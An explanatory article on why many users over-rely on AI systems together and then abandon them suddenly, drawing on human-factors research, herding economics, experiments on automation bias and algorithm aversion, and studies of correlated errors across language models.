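# Correlated Over-reliance on AI Systems and Their Sudden Abandonment

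## What does it mean for many users to over-rely on AI, or abandon it, together?

Correlated over-reliance on AI occurs when many people accept the output of AI systems, at the same time and on the same kinds of question, when they would be better off checking it or doing the work themselves. Sudden abandonment occurs when many people stop using AI for a task within days or weeks. Research on both draws on older work in economics and in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. Human factors researchers have long asked why pilots and plant operators trust automation too much or too little, and economists have asked why investors move in herds. Few studies combine the two questions. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) notes that most experiments on reliance show one person one AI suggestion and record whether that person accepts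 it. These experiments leave out what people learn over months and what they pick up from colleagues.

Suppose forty claims handlers at an insurance company get an AI assistant that reads policy documents and tells them whether a loss is covered. In January they look up the clause behind every answer. The answers are nearly always right and each check takes ten minutes, so by June hardly anyone checks. In September a customer's lawyer shows that the assistant has been applying a flood clause that the company withdrew the year before. The news spreads on Monday, and by Friday all forty handlers are back to reading the policies themselves.

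The facts given don't establish that the handlers trusted the assistant too much at first or too little later, though both may be true.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust in people and in machines, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the result is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person actually does. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a system but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because starting it takes more effort than it saves. A claims handler who doubts an AI assistant may still use it all day because they cannot meet their target without it.

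Biswas's model gives users of an AI assistant three options. They can work alone, accept the assistant's answer unchecked, or use the answer after verifying it against another source. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance more narrowly, as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation. This definition makes it possible to separate two kinds of loss. Users can follow the AI too often or too seldom overall, or they can follow it about as often as they should but pick the wrong answers to follow.

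Calibration is the match between a user's trust and the system's capability. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds this capability and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. They add that trust can be more or less specific, which matters a good deal for AI. Suppose the assistant is excellent on burst pipes and poor on floods. A handler with one general level of trust in it may trust it the right amount on average, but too little on burst pipes and too much on floods.

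Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, gave the resulting failures of reliance their standard names. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring a machine properly. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, and false alarms are a common cause of it. Lee and See describe cases of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

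For AI, then, over-reliance means accepting output when checking it or working alone *would be expected* to do better. Under-reliance means working without AI when using it would be expected to do better. Expectation is essential to both definitions.

### Bad outcomes and bad decisions

Many researchers use a simpler definition. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a review of about 60 papers, says that over-reliance occurs when users start accepting incorrect AI outputs. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) likewise describes overtrust as relying on an AI that turns out to be wrong. This makes over-reliance easy to measure, because a researcher who knows the right answers can count how often users accept wrong ones. But the count also includes cases where the user had good reason to accept the output and the AI happened to be wrong.

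Biswas gives an example in which an AI's answer is fully right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%. If these score 1, 0.5 and 0, accepting every answer scores 0.85 on average, so a handler who gets 70% of questions right alone should plainly not work without the AI. Whether to check its answers is a closer call. Suppose a handler who checks repairs half of the partly right answers, spots 60% of the wrong ones, and solves 70% of those unaided. Checking then raises the average score from 0.85 to about 0.92. If ten minutes of work is worth more than that gain, the handler does best to accept answers unchecked, even though one in ten will be outright wrong. Forty handlers with five questions a day each would then pass on about twenty wrong answers daily, without any of them over-relying.

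These handlers score 0.15 per question on an outcome-based measure of over-reliance, but their regret, the value they lose compared with the best choice available to them in advance, is zero. The two measures can also rank situations in opposite orders. In Biswas's simulations, users with a poor AI and hard tasks had the highest over-reliance score (0.280) but moderate regret (0.167), because they would have done badly alone too. Users with a good AI and hard tasks scored only 0.119 on over-reliance but had the highest regret (0.441). Because the users were simulated, these figures don't show how common either situation is. The choice of measure would still matter a great deal if researchers followed *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), which proposes making the measurement of over-reliance central to research on large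 language models, the systems behind chatbots.

The answer also depends on the stakes. Ten minutes of checking may be wasteful for a £200 carpet claim but clearly required for a £200,000 house claim. Whether the handlers over-relied in June depends on which claims they approved with little checking and what they had reason to believe then, so September's news isn't enough by itself to decide the question.

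People tend to judge others' decisions by how they turn out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when they read that the operation succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the patient died, though both versions stated the same risk. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and also found that outcomes affected the ratings.

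Baron and Hershey allow that an outcome can properly change a person's estimate of the odds in later decisions of the same kind. One more wrong answer from a system that everyone expects to fail one time in ten should barely change that estimate. An error caused by a withdrawn flood clause should change it more, because the assistant has probably been wrong on every claim that depended on the clause and will go on being wrong until someone fixes it. The handlers therefore had good reason to stop using it for flood claims, but they needed a separate reason to stop using it for burst pipes in the same week.

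### Lower trust, less use, switching and abandonment

"They gave up on the AI" can describe several different events. Handlers may trust the AI less but use it just as much, as with the handler who has a target to meet. They may also use it less without losing trust in it, because fewer claims come in or because they have grown more confident in their own reading of the policies. Peters and Visser cite earlier research in which operators left automation off when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves, so a rise in self-confidence can be enough to reduce use. Handlers may also switch to a rival assistant and rely on AI as much as ever. Strictly, abandonment means that they stop using AI for the task at all.

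The last two cases look the same to the assistant's vendor, because in both the account becomes inactive. A drop in log-ins to one product is therefore weak evidence that people have abandoned AI, and even weaker evidence of what they think of it.

People also abandon AI for particular tasks rather than for all their work. In a British example from June 2026, several police forces had begun using commercial AI tools to help with court statements before anyone had fully assessed them, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*, which drew on the *Financial Times*. Alex Murray, the head of a new national centre, Police.AI, stepped in to stop some of this but kept arguing for AI in other police work, such as searching CCTV footage.

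### Four sources of joint behaviour

Suppose the company's records show that forty people stopped checking the AI's output in the spring and forty people stopped using it in one week of September. Quite different processes could have produced either pattern.

A common cause acts on each person separately, so nobody needs to notice what anyone else is doing. The handlers all use the same assistant, and each finds it reliable from their own experience and checks its work less. In September they all read the same email. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) describes a similar case in finance, where interest rates jump, shares become less attractive, and investors sell at the same time without having watched one another. Similar behaviour among people who have no contact is a sign of a common cause. A handler alone in a distant branch, with the same assistant and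 the same email, changes behaviour when the others do. A shared system can also produce correlated errors, giving many users the same wrong answers at once.

A newcomer who joins in May has no experience with the assistant, but she sees that experienced colleagues have stopped looking up clauses and concludes that they must have good reasons. She therefore raises her estimate of the assistant's accuracy. (When people follow earlier choices whatever their own evidence says, economists call it an information cascade.) An observer can recognize this inference from others' choices because people change their behavior after the colleagues they watch, and experienced colleagues influence them more. If the company published a reliable accuracy figure, much of this influence would disappear, because she would no longer need to guess.

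Another newcomer might think no better of the assistant than before but stop checking anyway, because nobody else checks and it feels fussy to be the only one. This is social proof, the added appeal an action gains from being common. An accuracy figure would do little to change her behavior. *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions* (Manski, 2000) draws the underlying distinction between interactions that work through a person's expectations and those that work through preferences. Both newcomers behave the same way, so telling them apart would require asking each how often she thinks the assistant is right, or hiding their colleagues' habits from them and seeing what changes.

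The head of claims may instead switch the assistant off. That one decision binds forty people, so use drops to zero on a particular date, but only among people the manager has authority over. The handlers may trust the assistant as much as before. Orders can also increase use. Parasuraman and Riley call it "abuse" when designers and managers impose automation without due regard for the people who must work with it. The police case looks like an order, though one applied unevenly. IBTimes UK reports a halt across England and Wales, while Murray speaks of intervening in some cases.

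Only inference and social proof count as herding, because they are the only cases in which people respond to what others do. By Bikhchandani and Sharma's test, an investor herds if learning what others have chosen reverses her decision. Nobody can observe what she would otherwise have chosen, and Bikhchandani and Sharma concede that it may be impossible in practice to tell herding from behavior that resembles it. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compares the difficulty to watching a person and a mirror image move almost simultaneously. An observer who knew nothing of optics could watch forever without working out whether one causes the other's movements or both respond to something else. Records of who used which AI system, and when, leave the same doubt. Manski recommends collecting better data through controlled experiments and by asking people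 what they expected.

The difference matters in practice. Suppose the company trains ten of the forty handlers to check flood claims. The other thirty will start to check more as well if handlers copy one another, but the training will help only the ten who received it if a common cause was behind the lapse.

### When moving together goes wrong

People can be right to adopt or abandon an AI system together. If the assistant works better than reading the policies by hand, all forty people are right to adopt it, and if an update ruins it, they are right to leave within a week. Bikhchandani and Sharma call it "spurious" herding when people with similar problems and similar information act alike, and they regard the result as efficient. Copying can also be sensible for a newcomer who knows less than the people she copies. But Bikhchandani and Sharma warn that imitation can lead a whole group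 to make a choice that its members' pooled knowledge would have ruled out, and that the group may then reverse all at once when the mistake comes to light.

Joint errors do more harm than scattered ones, even when the average number of errors is the same. Suppose each of the forty handlers gets one claim in ten wrong. If the mistakes are scattered, about four handlers err on any given claim, and a colleague can usually correct them. If the mistakes coincide, all forty get the same claim wrong, so a second opinion or an appeal to another handler doesn't help. Because nobody disagrees, nothing prompts a closer look, and the error can go unnoticed for months. When it is discovered, the company has to reopen all the affected flood claims in the same week that its staff have gone back to reading policies by hand.

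## Why does a person trust an AI too much, then drop it after an error?

Even if a claims handler had been the assistant's only user, she could have stopped checking its work by June and stopped using it in September. Psychologists have studied both over-trust and abandonment after an error in individuals, mostly in separate experiments. The two are connected because a person who stops checking an AI also stops seeing most of its errors. She may then overestimate its accuracy by the time she learns of one.

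### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than other evidence, including one's own judgment. It can lead people to follow a wrong suggestion, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. For example, an insurance claims handler shows automation bias if she reads a policy and decides it covers the loss, then changes her answer because the AI assistant disagrees, without rereading the clause. The idea dates from the 1990s.

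Users can mistake the fluency or length of a chatbot's answer for accuracy, according to earlier research cited by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. Conversation can also increase misplaced trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had a language model give students the wrong answer to a question that each student had already answered correctly and with great confidence. When the model only stated its answer, 17% of the students switched to it, compared with 42% when the model could argue for its answer in a chat of up to five minutes.

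Checking also takes effort, and people find ways to avoid it. Liu and colleagues planted false information in a chatbot's answers and gave 77 people three tasks: a quiz, an article to summarize and a trip to plan. The people who let more of the false information into their work tended to skip careful reading at the start and to copy whole sections at once. Some hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, but accepted the false information anyway. Asking the same chatbot again is easy, but it doesn't verify the answer because it brings in no other source. The participants had a time limit and were told to use the chatbot, so we can't tell from this experiment how common these habits are in ordinary work.

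A person who rarely checks an AI's answers finds few of its errors. Suppose a handler asks the assistant 100 questions a month and it gets ten wrong. If she checks every answer, she finds all ten errors. If she checks five at random, she has about a 58% chance of finding none, and may well consider the whole month a success. Checking then seems even less worthwhile, so she checks less the next month. Customers will report some of the errors she misses, but a customer who is paid more than the policy covers has little reason to complain.

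Jones and colleagues tested what people learn about an AI when nobody tells them whether it was right. Each student discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, the model always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. On the fifth, where students had little confidence in their own answer, it always disagreed with them. When students learned the correct answer after every conversation, 95% of those with the reliable model adopted its fifth answer, compared with 61% of those with the unreliable one. In a second experiment without that feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%, so the four wrong answers had almost no effect on whether students followed the model.

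Reliance in these experiments was high from the start and fell only when feedback exposed errors. In a survey afterwards, students who had received no feedback rated the unreliable model as wrong more often than the reliable one, but they had still followed it just as readily on the last question.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces the person's own reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person deliberately hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps control of the reasoning. Their three experiments, with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than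 the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

In the first experiment, 359 people tried seven puzzles. About a third worked alone. The rest could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if wrong. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

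Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as they saw more wrong answers, probably because nobody told them which answers were wrong.

Whether these people over-relied depends on the definition. They accepted many wrong answers, but if the chatbot was right half the time, people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, slightly more than people working alone. They did skip an easy check, since adding a 10-cent ball to a $1.10 bat gives $1.20, which shows that the answer is wrong. Some of their trust may have been reasonable at the start, because everyday use may have taught them to expect a chatbot to be right far more than half the time. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender,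 study finds*, Shaw says the experiments are a demonstration of the phenomenon "rather than a complete map of AI use in the wild."

In a second experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles, but there was no reliable sign that the time limit made them worse at telling good advice from bad.

The third experiment tested a remedy on 450 people. Some earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. The others received neither bonuses nor feedback. Among people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong, payment and feedback raised the share of faulty answers they rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%. People who received payment and feedback also followed the chatbot's correct answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they hadn't simply become suspicious of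 the AI.

The people who received payment and feedback may have just thought harder. On one puzzle that everyone had to solve without AI, payment and feedback raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2%. But people in this group still accepted more than half of the faulty answers they saw, and solved only 45.5% of the puzzles on which the AI was wrong. Because the payment and feedback came together, their separate effects are unknown. This matters to employers, who can easily offer a bonus for accuracy but often can't tell staff within seconds whether an answer was right.

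Some people were much more likely than others to follow the AI when it was wrong. Across the three experiments, people who expressed more trust in AI did so more often, and people who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test did so less often. When people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong the rest of the time.

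### What a visible error does

A single error can justify a large loss of trust. Suppose a handler thinks that the assistant is either good, with 1% of its answers wrong, or poor, with 20% wrong, and is 90% sure that it is good. An error is twenty times as likely from a poor assistant as from a good one, so one error should cut her confidence that it is good to about 31%. A correct answer is much weaker evidence, because even a poor assistant is right 80% of the time. She would have to confirm about 14 correct answers in a row to return to 90%, which would take more than two hours at ten minutes each. Answers she never checked can't restore her confidence, and if she stops using the assistant, she won't get new ones to check.

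*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports a reaction that is harder to defend. In the first of its five studies, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done. Before the main task, some saw 15 predictions by a statistical model along with the true results, some made 15 predictions themselves and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to tie their bonus to the model's predictions or their own.

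Across the five studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion. They compared it to how a driver excuses their own bad choice of route but loses confidence in a GPS that makes the same mistake.

Participants in that first study had to make a single choice for all ten predictions that earned a bonus. People may be less likely to drop an algorithm entirely when they have other options. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly.

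A more recent experiment with generative AI found a milder response to errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. Depending on the group, one, three or five attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The researchers drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best to bid what they think the chance is worth.

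Reliance fell only gradually as errors increased, with an average bid of 27 cents after one error in ten, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often for them as it had in the demonstration, and had cared only about their average winnings, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Compared with those bids, they undervalued the tool most when it was most accurate, and reacted too little to additional errors. The comparison is rough because success also depended on how well each person described the diagram, and many people dislike gambling. The experiment also differed from office life because participants saw every success as well as every failure, followed by a summary of the results.

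Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to damage trust more than errors on hard ones, since a tool that fails at simple things seems unpredictable. The average bids were 23 cents after easy-task errors and 25 cents after hard-task errors, a difference that could be chance. Easy-task errors did lower people's ratings of how useful AI would be to them slightly more than hard-task errors did. In an unplanned follow-up analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid significantly less after five easy-task errors than after five hard-task errors. If that result holds up, errors on easy tasks may put novices off the most.

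In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used a betting game to study how long the damage to trust lasts. Players saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then learned whether it was correct. For one group, the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy throughout. Another group got ten normal questions, then five on which the AI was confidently wrong, then 45 normal ones.

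Bets averaged about 7 cents in the first group and 5 cents in the second. After the bad run, the second group also earned less per question, about 4.0 cents compared with 5.2 cents in the first. Five correct answers given with low confidence reduced bets less, but earnings still fell to 4.2 cents per question.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confidently wrong answers. One such answer lowered later bets by about half a cent, which could have been chance. Three lowered them by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4. Seven or nine lowered bets no further, although players' earnings kept falling. Players who saw five errors eventually judged the AI's answers almost as accurately as people who had seen no bad run (90% correct against 92%), but they still bet less in the last 20 questions (5.3 cents against 6.8).

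The experiment is good evidence that trust can recover slowly even after a system returns to normal, but it covered a very short period, with games averaging less than seven minutes. The bets also measured players' confidence in their own reading of the AI, which isn't quite the same as trust in its answers. Players couldn't stop using the AI partway through, so we can't tell from the experiment how many would have abandoned it.

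### Do people dislike algorithms or prefer them?

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) seemed to contradict Dietvorst and colleagues. In six experiments, ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

Much of the conflict comes from differences in what people had seen before they chose. Logg and colleagues mainly compared how people responded to advice under different labels, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues compared people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes with people who hadn't. The same person can prefer an algorithm at first and abandon it after seeing it err. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites a 2017 experiment by Prahl and Van Swol that also found lower reliance after people saw an algorithm err. It suggests that people may start with inflated expectations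 of an algorithm's accuracy and then doubt that it can learn from its mistakes.

Jones and colleagues' results fit this account fairly well. In their fourth experiment, which gave students feedback, AI advisors persuaded them 83% of the time and human advisors 65%. Having a perfect record rather than a mixed one also increased an AI's influence more than a human's. This could mean people punish an AI more for errors, as Dietvorst and colleagues would predict, or that they give it more credit for being right.

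Trust in AI depends on the task as well as the timing. In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Jackson Lu of MIT and seven colleagues propose that people prefer AI to humans only when they both think the AI is more capable and think the task doesn't require attention to a person's individual circumstances. Their analysis of 163 earlier studies, containing more than 82,000 reactions, supported the idea, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025). For example, people tend to favor AI for detecting fraud but resist it for therapy and job interviews.

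Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from experiments with 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that consumers' resistance depends strongly on context, is changing rapidly, and often results from how researchers study it. Neither meta-analysis focuses on what happens after an error. A small average aversion doesn't rule out abandonment, because a person with no objection to AI in general can still drop a particular system that has embarrassed them.

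### How trust affects the next decision

A person's current trust in an AI also affects how they treat its next piece of advice. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had people work through 30 problems with a simulated AI. Twenty doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms, and the other participants answered science questions. For each problem, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final choice, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

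When doctors and the AI disagreed at first, doctors whose trust was high accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. A person who loses trust after accepting a wrong answer is therefore at risk of rejecting a correct one on the next case.

Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because anyone who accepts more advice of every kind will accept more bad advice and reject less good advice, even if they are no worse at telling the two apart. The researchers also didn't assign trust at random, so doctors with low trust may have differed from the others in ways that affected their decisions.

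Their follow-up experiments give stronger evidence that very high and very low trust made people's decisions less accurate. When trust was low, the AI gave reasons for its answer, and when trust was high, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. These explanations reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by up to 20%. When trust was high, making people wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced over-reliance. Showing the explanations all the time was less effective, and showing supporting explanations on every case made diagnoses less accurate. A warning seems to help most when a person is about to be careless, but it is hard to time outside an experiment because most people don't report their trust after every answer.

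None of these experiments can show whether a group of users would change their reliance on an AI together, because participants made decisions without seeing other users' choices. The averages can misleadingly suggest that they would. In the betting game, a whole group's bets fell at the same point, but only because the researchers gave everyone the five confidently wrong answers between the eleventh and fifteenth questions. If each player had met those answers at a different time, they might all have reacted just as strongly without any sudden drop in the group's average.

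## Do users go wrong together because their AI systems make the same mistakes?

A shared AI system is a common cause, which is how all forty claims handlers could get flood claims wrong without copying one another. (It can also act as a shared signal in an information cascade, but only if people watch one another.)

A possible remedy is to use more than one AI system. Half the office could switch to a rival assistant, or each handler could check the first assistant's answers against a second assistant's. How much this helps depends on how often different systems make the same mistakes.

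### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can ruin every field if all the farmers plant the same variety. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a comparable disaster.

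In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The evaluators are less accurate than the algorithm, but they make separate mistakes, while the algorithm gives both firms the same list. One firm, picked at random, hires its first choice, and the other then hires the highest-ranked person left on its own list.

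If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second usually does worse than it seems to, because it has to take the second name on a list whose errors have already affected the first hire. A separate list would give it an independent ranking of the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that when two equally accurate lists disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either list is better on average than the second name on that list. They also assume that a firm does better when a less accurate rival has chosen before it. Under these conditions, they prove that an algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm should use it whatever the other does, but not accurate enough to make up for the loss of a second, independent ranking. Both firms then adopt it, and together they hire worse people than they would have hired with their own evaluators.

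This doesn't show that such losses are common or large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a hiring market with shared advice and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that some common objections to monoculture fail and that the rest are not decisive. The hiring result also has little to do with insurance, where claims handlers don't compete for claims and the problem is that they all get the same claim wrong.

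*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies joint failures, in which every model errs on the same case. One cause is a gap in shared training data. Suppose one policy in 1,000 contains an unusual clause, and three developers train their models on the same 1,000 randomly chosen policies. There is a 37% chance that none of those policies contains the clause, in which case none of the models would learn about it. If each developer collected its own random 1,000 policies, the chance that all three would miss the clause would be only 5%. Products from rival companies can therefore fail on the same cases if the companies trained them on much the same text.

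### How much is a second opinion worth?

Statisticians can express the value of several overlapping opinions as an effective number of independent sources. Suppose *N* AI systems make errors of similar size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. A correlation of 0 means that one system's error gives no hint of another's, and a correlation of 1 means that their errors rise and fall together exactly. The effective number is then

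*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives this formula from the variance of an average, which measures how widely the average scatters. Averaging *N* independent sources divides a single source's variance by *N*, because their errors partly cancel. If the errors are correlated, the shared part doesn't cancel, so the variance is 1 + (*N* − 1)*r* times as large as it would be with independent errors. The formula gives the number of independent sources whose average would have the same variance.

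For three models with a correlation of 0.77, the effective number is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2. Adding more models with the same correlation raises this number only slightly. It would be 1.26 for ten models, and it can never exceed 1 / 0.77, or about 1.3.

The figure of 0.77 comes from Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, who asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The questions had all resolved between 2019 and 2025. Spiro took each model's stated probability and subtracted 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Some models had probably met the answers in training, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 27% of questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation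 barely changed, at 0.78. (Spiro gives the effective number as about 1.3, but this is the limit for an unlimited supply of such models rather than the value for three.)

These correlations don't establish that the models share faults. Suppose two forecasters ignore the questions and flip separate coins to choose between 40% and 60% each time. If half of the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.96, because both forecasts are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. Some of the 0.77 correlation must reflect events that nobody could have predicted with confidence. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but this comparison is fair only if the earlier research calculated errors in the same way.

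Some of the models' error was probably avoidable. The Metaculus community had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. But the human forecasters could follow the news, while the models got only a title and some background.

Shared errors also make agreement less informative. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a unanimous panel looks the same to its user whether it is right or wrong. Suppose a claims handler asks three assistants whether a policy covers a loss, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right about 98% of the time. If they instead give one common answer 77% of the time and answer independently otherwise, the correlation between their errors is 0.77, and a unanimous answer is right only about 82% of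 the time, compared with 80% for a single assistant.

A handler who doesn't know about the overlap will probably be too confident. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which people often treated correlated evidence as independent. Asking a second chatbot feels like checking, so a handler who does this may over-rely on AI more than one who knows she hasn't checked.

### Do different models give the same wrong answers?

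Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. On HELM, a public leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. If models picked among the three wrong options at random, two wrong models would agree a third of the time, but they agreed 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with about 13% by chance.

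Kim and colleagues found that pairs of models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often on wrong answers. Pairs of more accurate models also did so, even after the researchers accounted for shared company and architecture. Someone who uses the two most accurate models to get independent advice may therefore be using the two whose errors are most alike.

Kim and colleagues then simulated employers who use language models to rank applicants and interview the top quarter. When 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had picked interviewees at random. Some of the rejected applicants may have been poor candidates, so the gap doesn't measure mistakes. But it shows that employers can reject the same people without using the same product or knowing about one another's choices.

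Spiro's three models and those in Kim and colleagues' simulation, such as GPT-4o mini, are now out of date, but more recent tests still find a lot of overlap in models' errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which answer was better in each of 400 pairs. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Five smaller, less accurate models had an error correlation of only 0.20 on the same task. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 now have successors too, and the exact figures may not hold for them.

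Consulting more AI models doesn't necessarily protect users from shared mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

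*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result in a field closer to insurance. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but a user who didn't already know the law would have had no easy way to tell which one.

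Models differ in how much they add to a combined forecast. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) combined forecasts from five models on 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made similar predictions, while Grok 4 and a model trained specially for forecasting differed more from them. Leaving Grok 4 out of the best combination lowered its score by about 1.7 points on a scale where 100 is perfect, even though Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1. A company that wants a useful second opinion should therefore test which products fail on different questions, instead of buying the two with the highest scores.

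In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models' forecasts for 104 football matches had an average correlation of 0.943, and averaging the forecasts added almost nothing. This agreement is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than correlated errors would be, because good forecasters should agree that a strong team will probably beat a weak one.

### Hard questions or shared faults?

Models can fail together because some questions are hard. Suppose two models answer 100 questions, and 80 are so easy that both models always get them right. On the other 20, each model has a 50% chance of being right, independently of the other. Each is then right 90% of the time overall. If each model's errors were spread evenly over all 100 questions, both would be wrong on about one question, but here both are wrong on about five. Their errors have a correlation of 0.44 over the whole test, even though they are independent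 on the hard questions, where a second opinion matters most.

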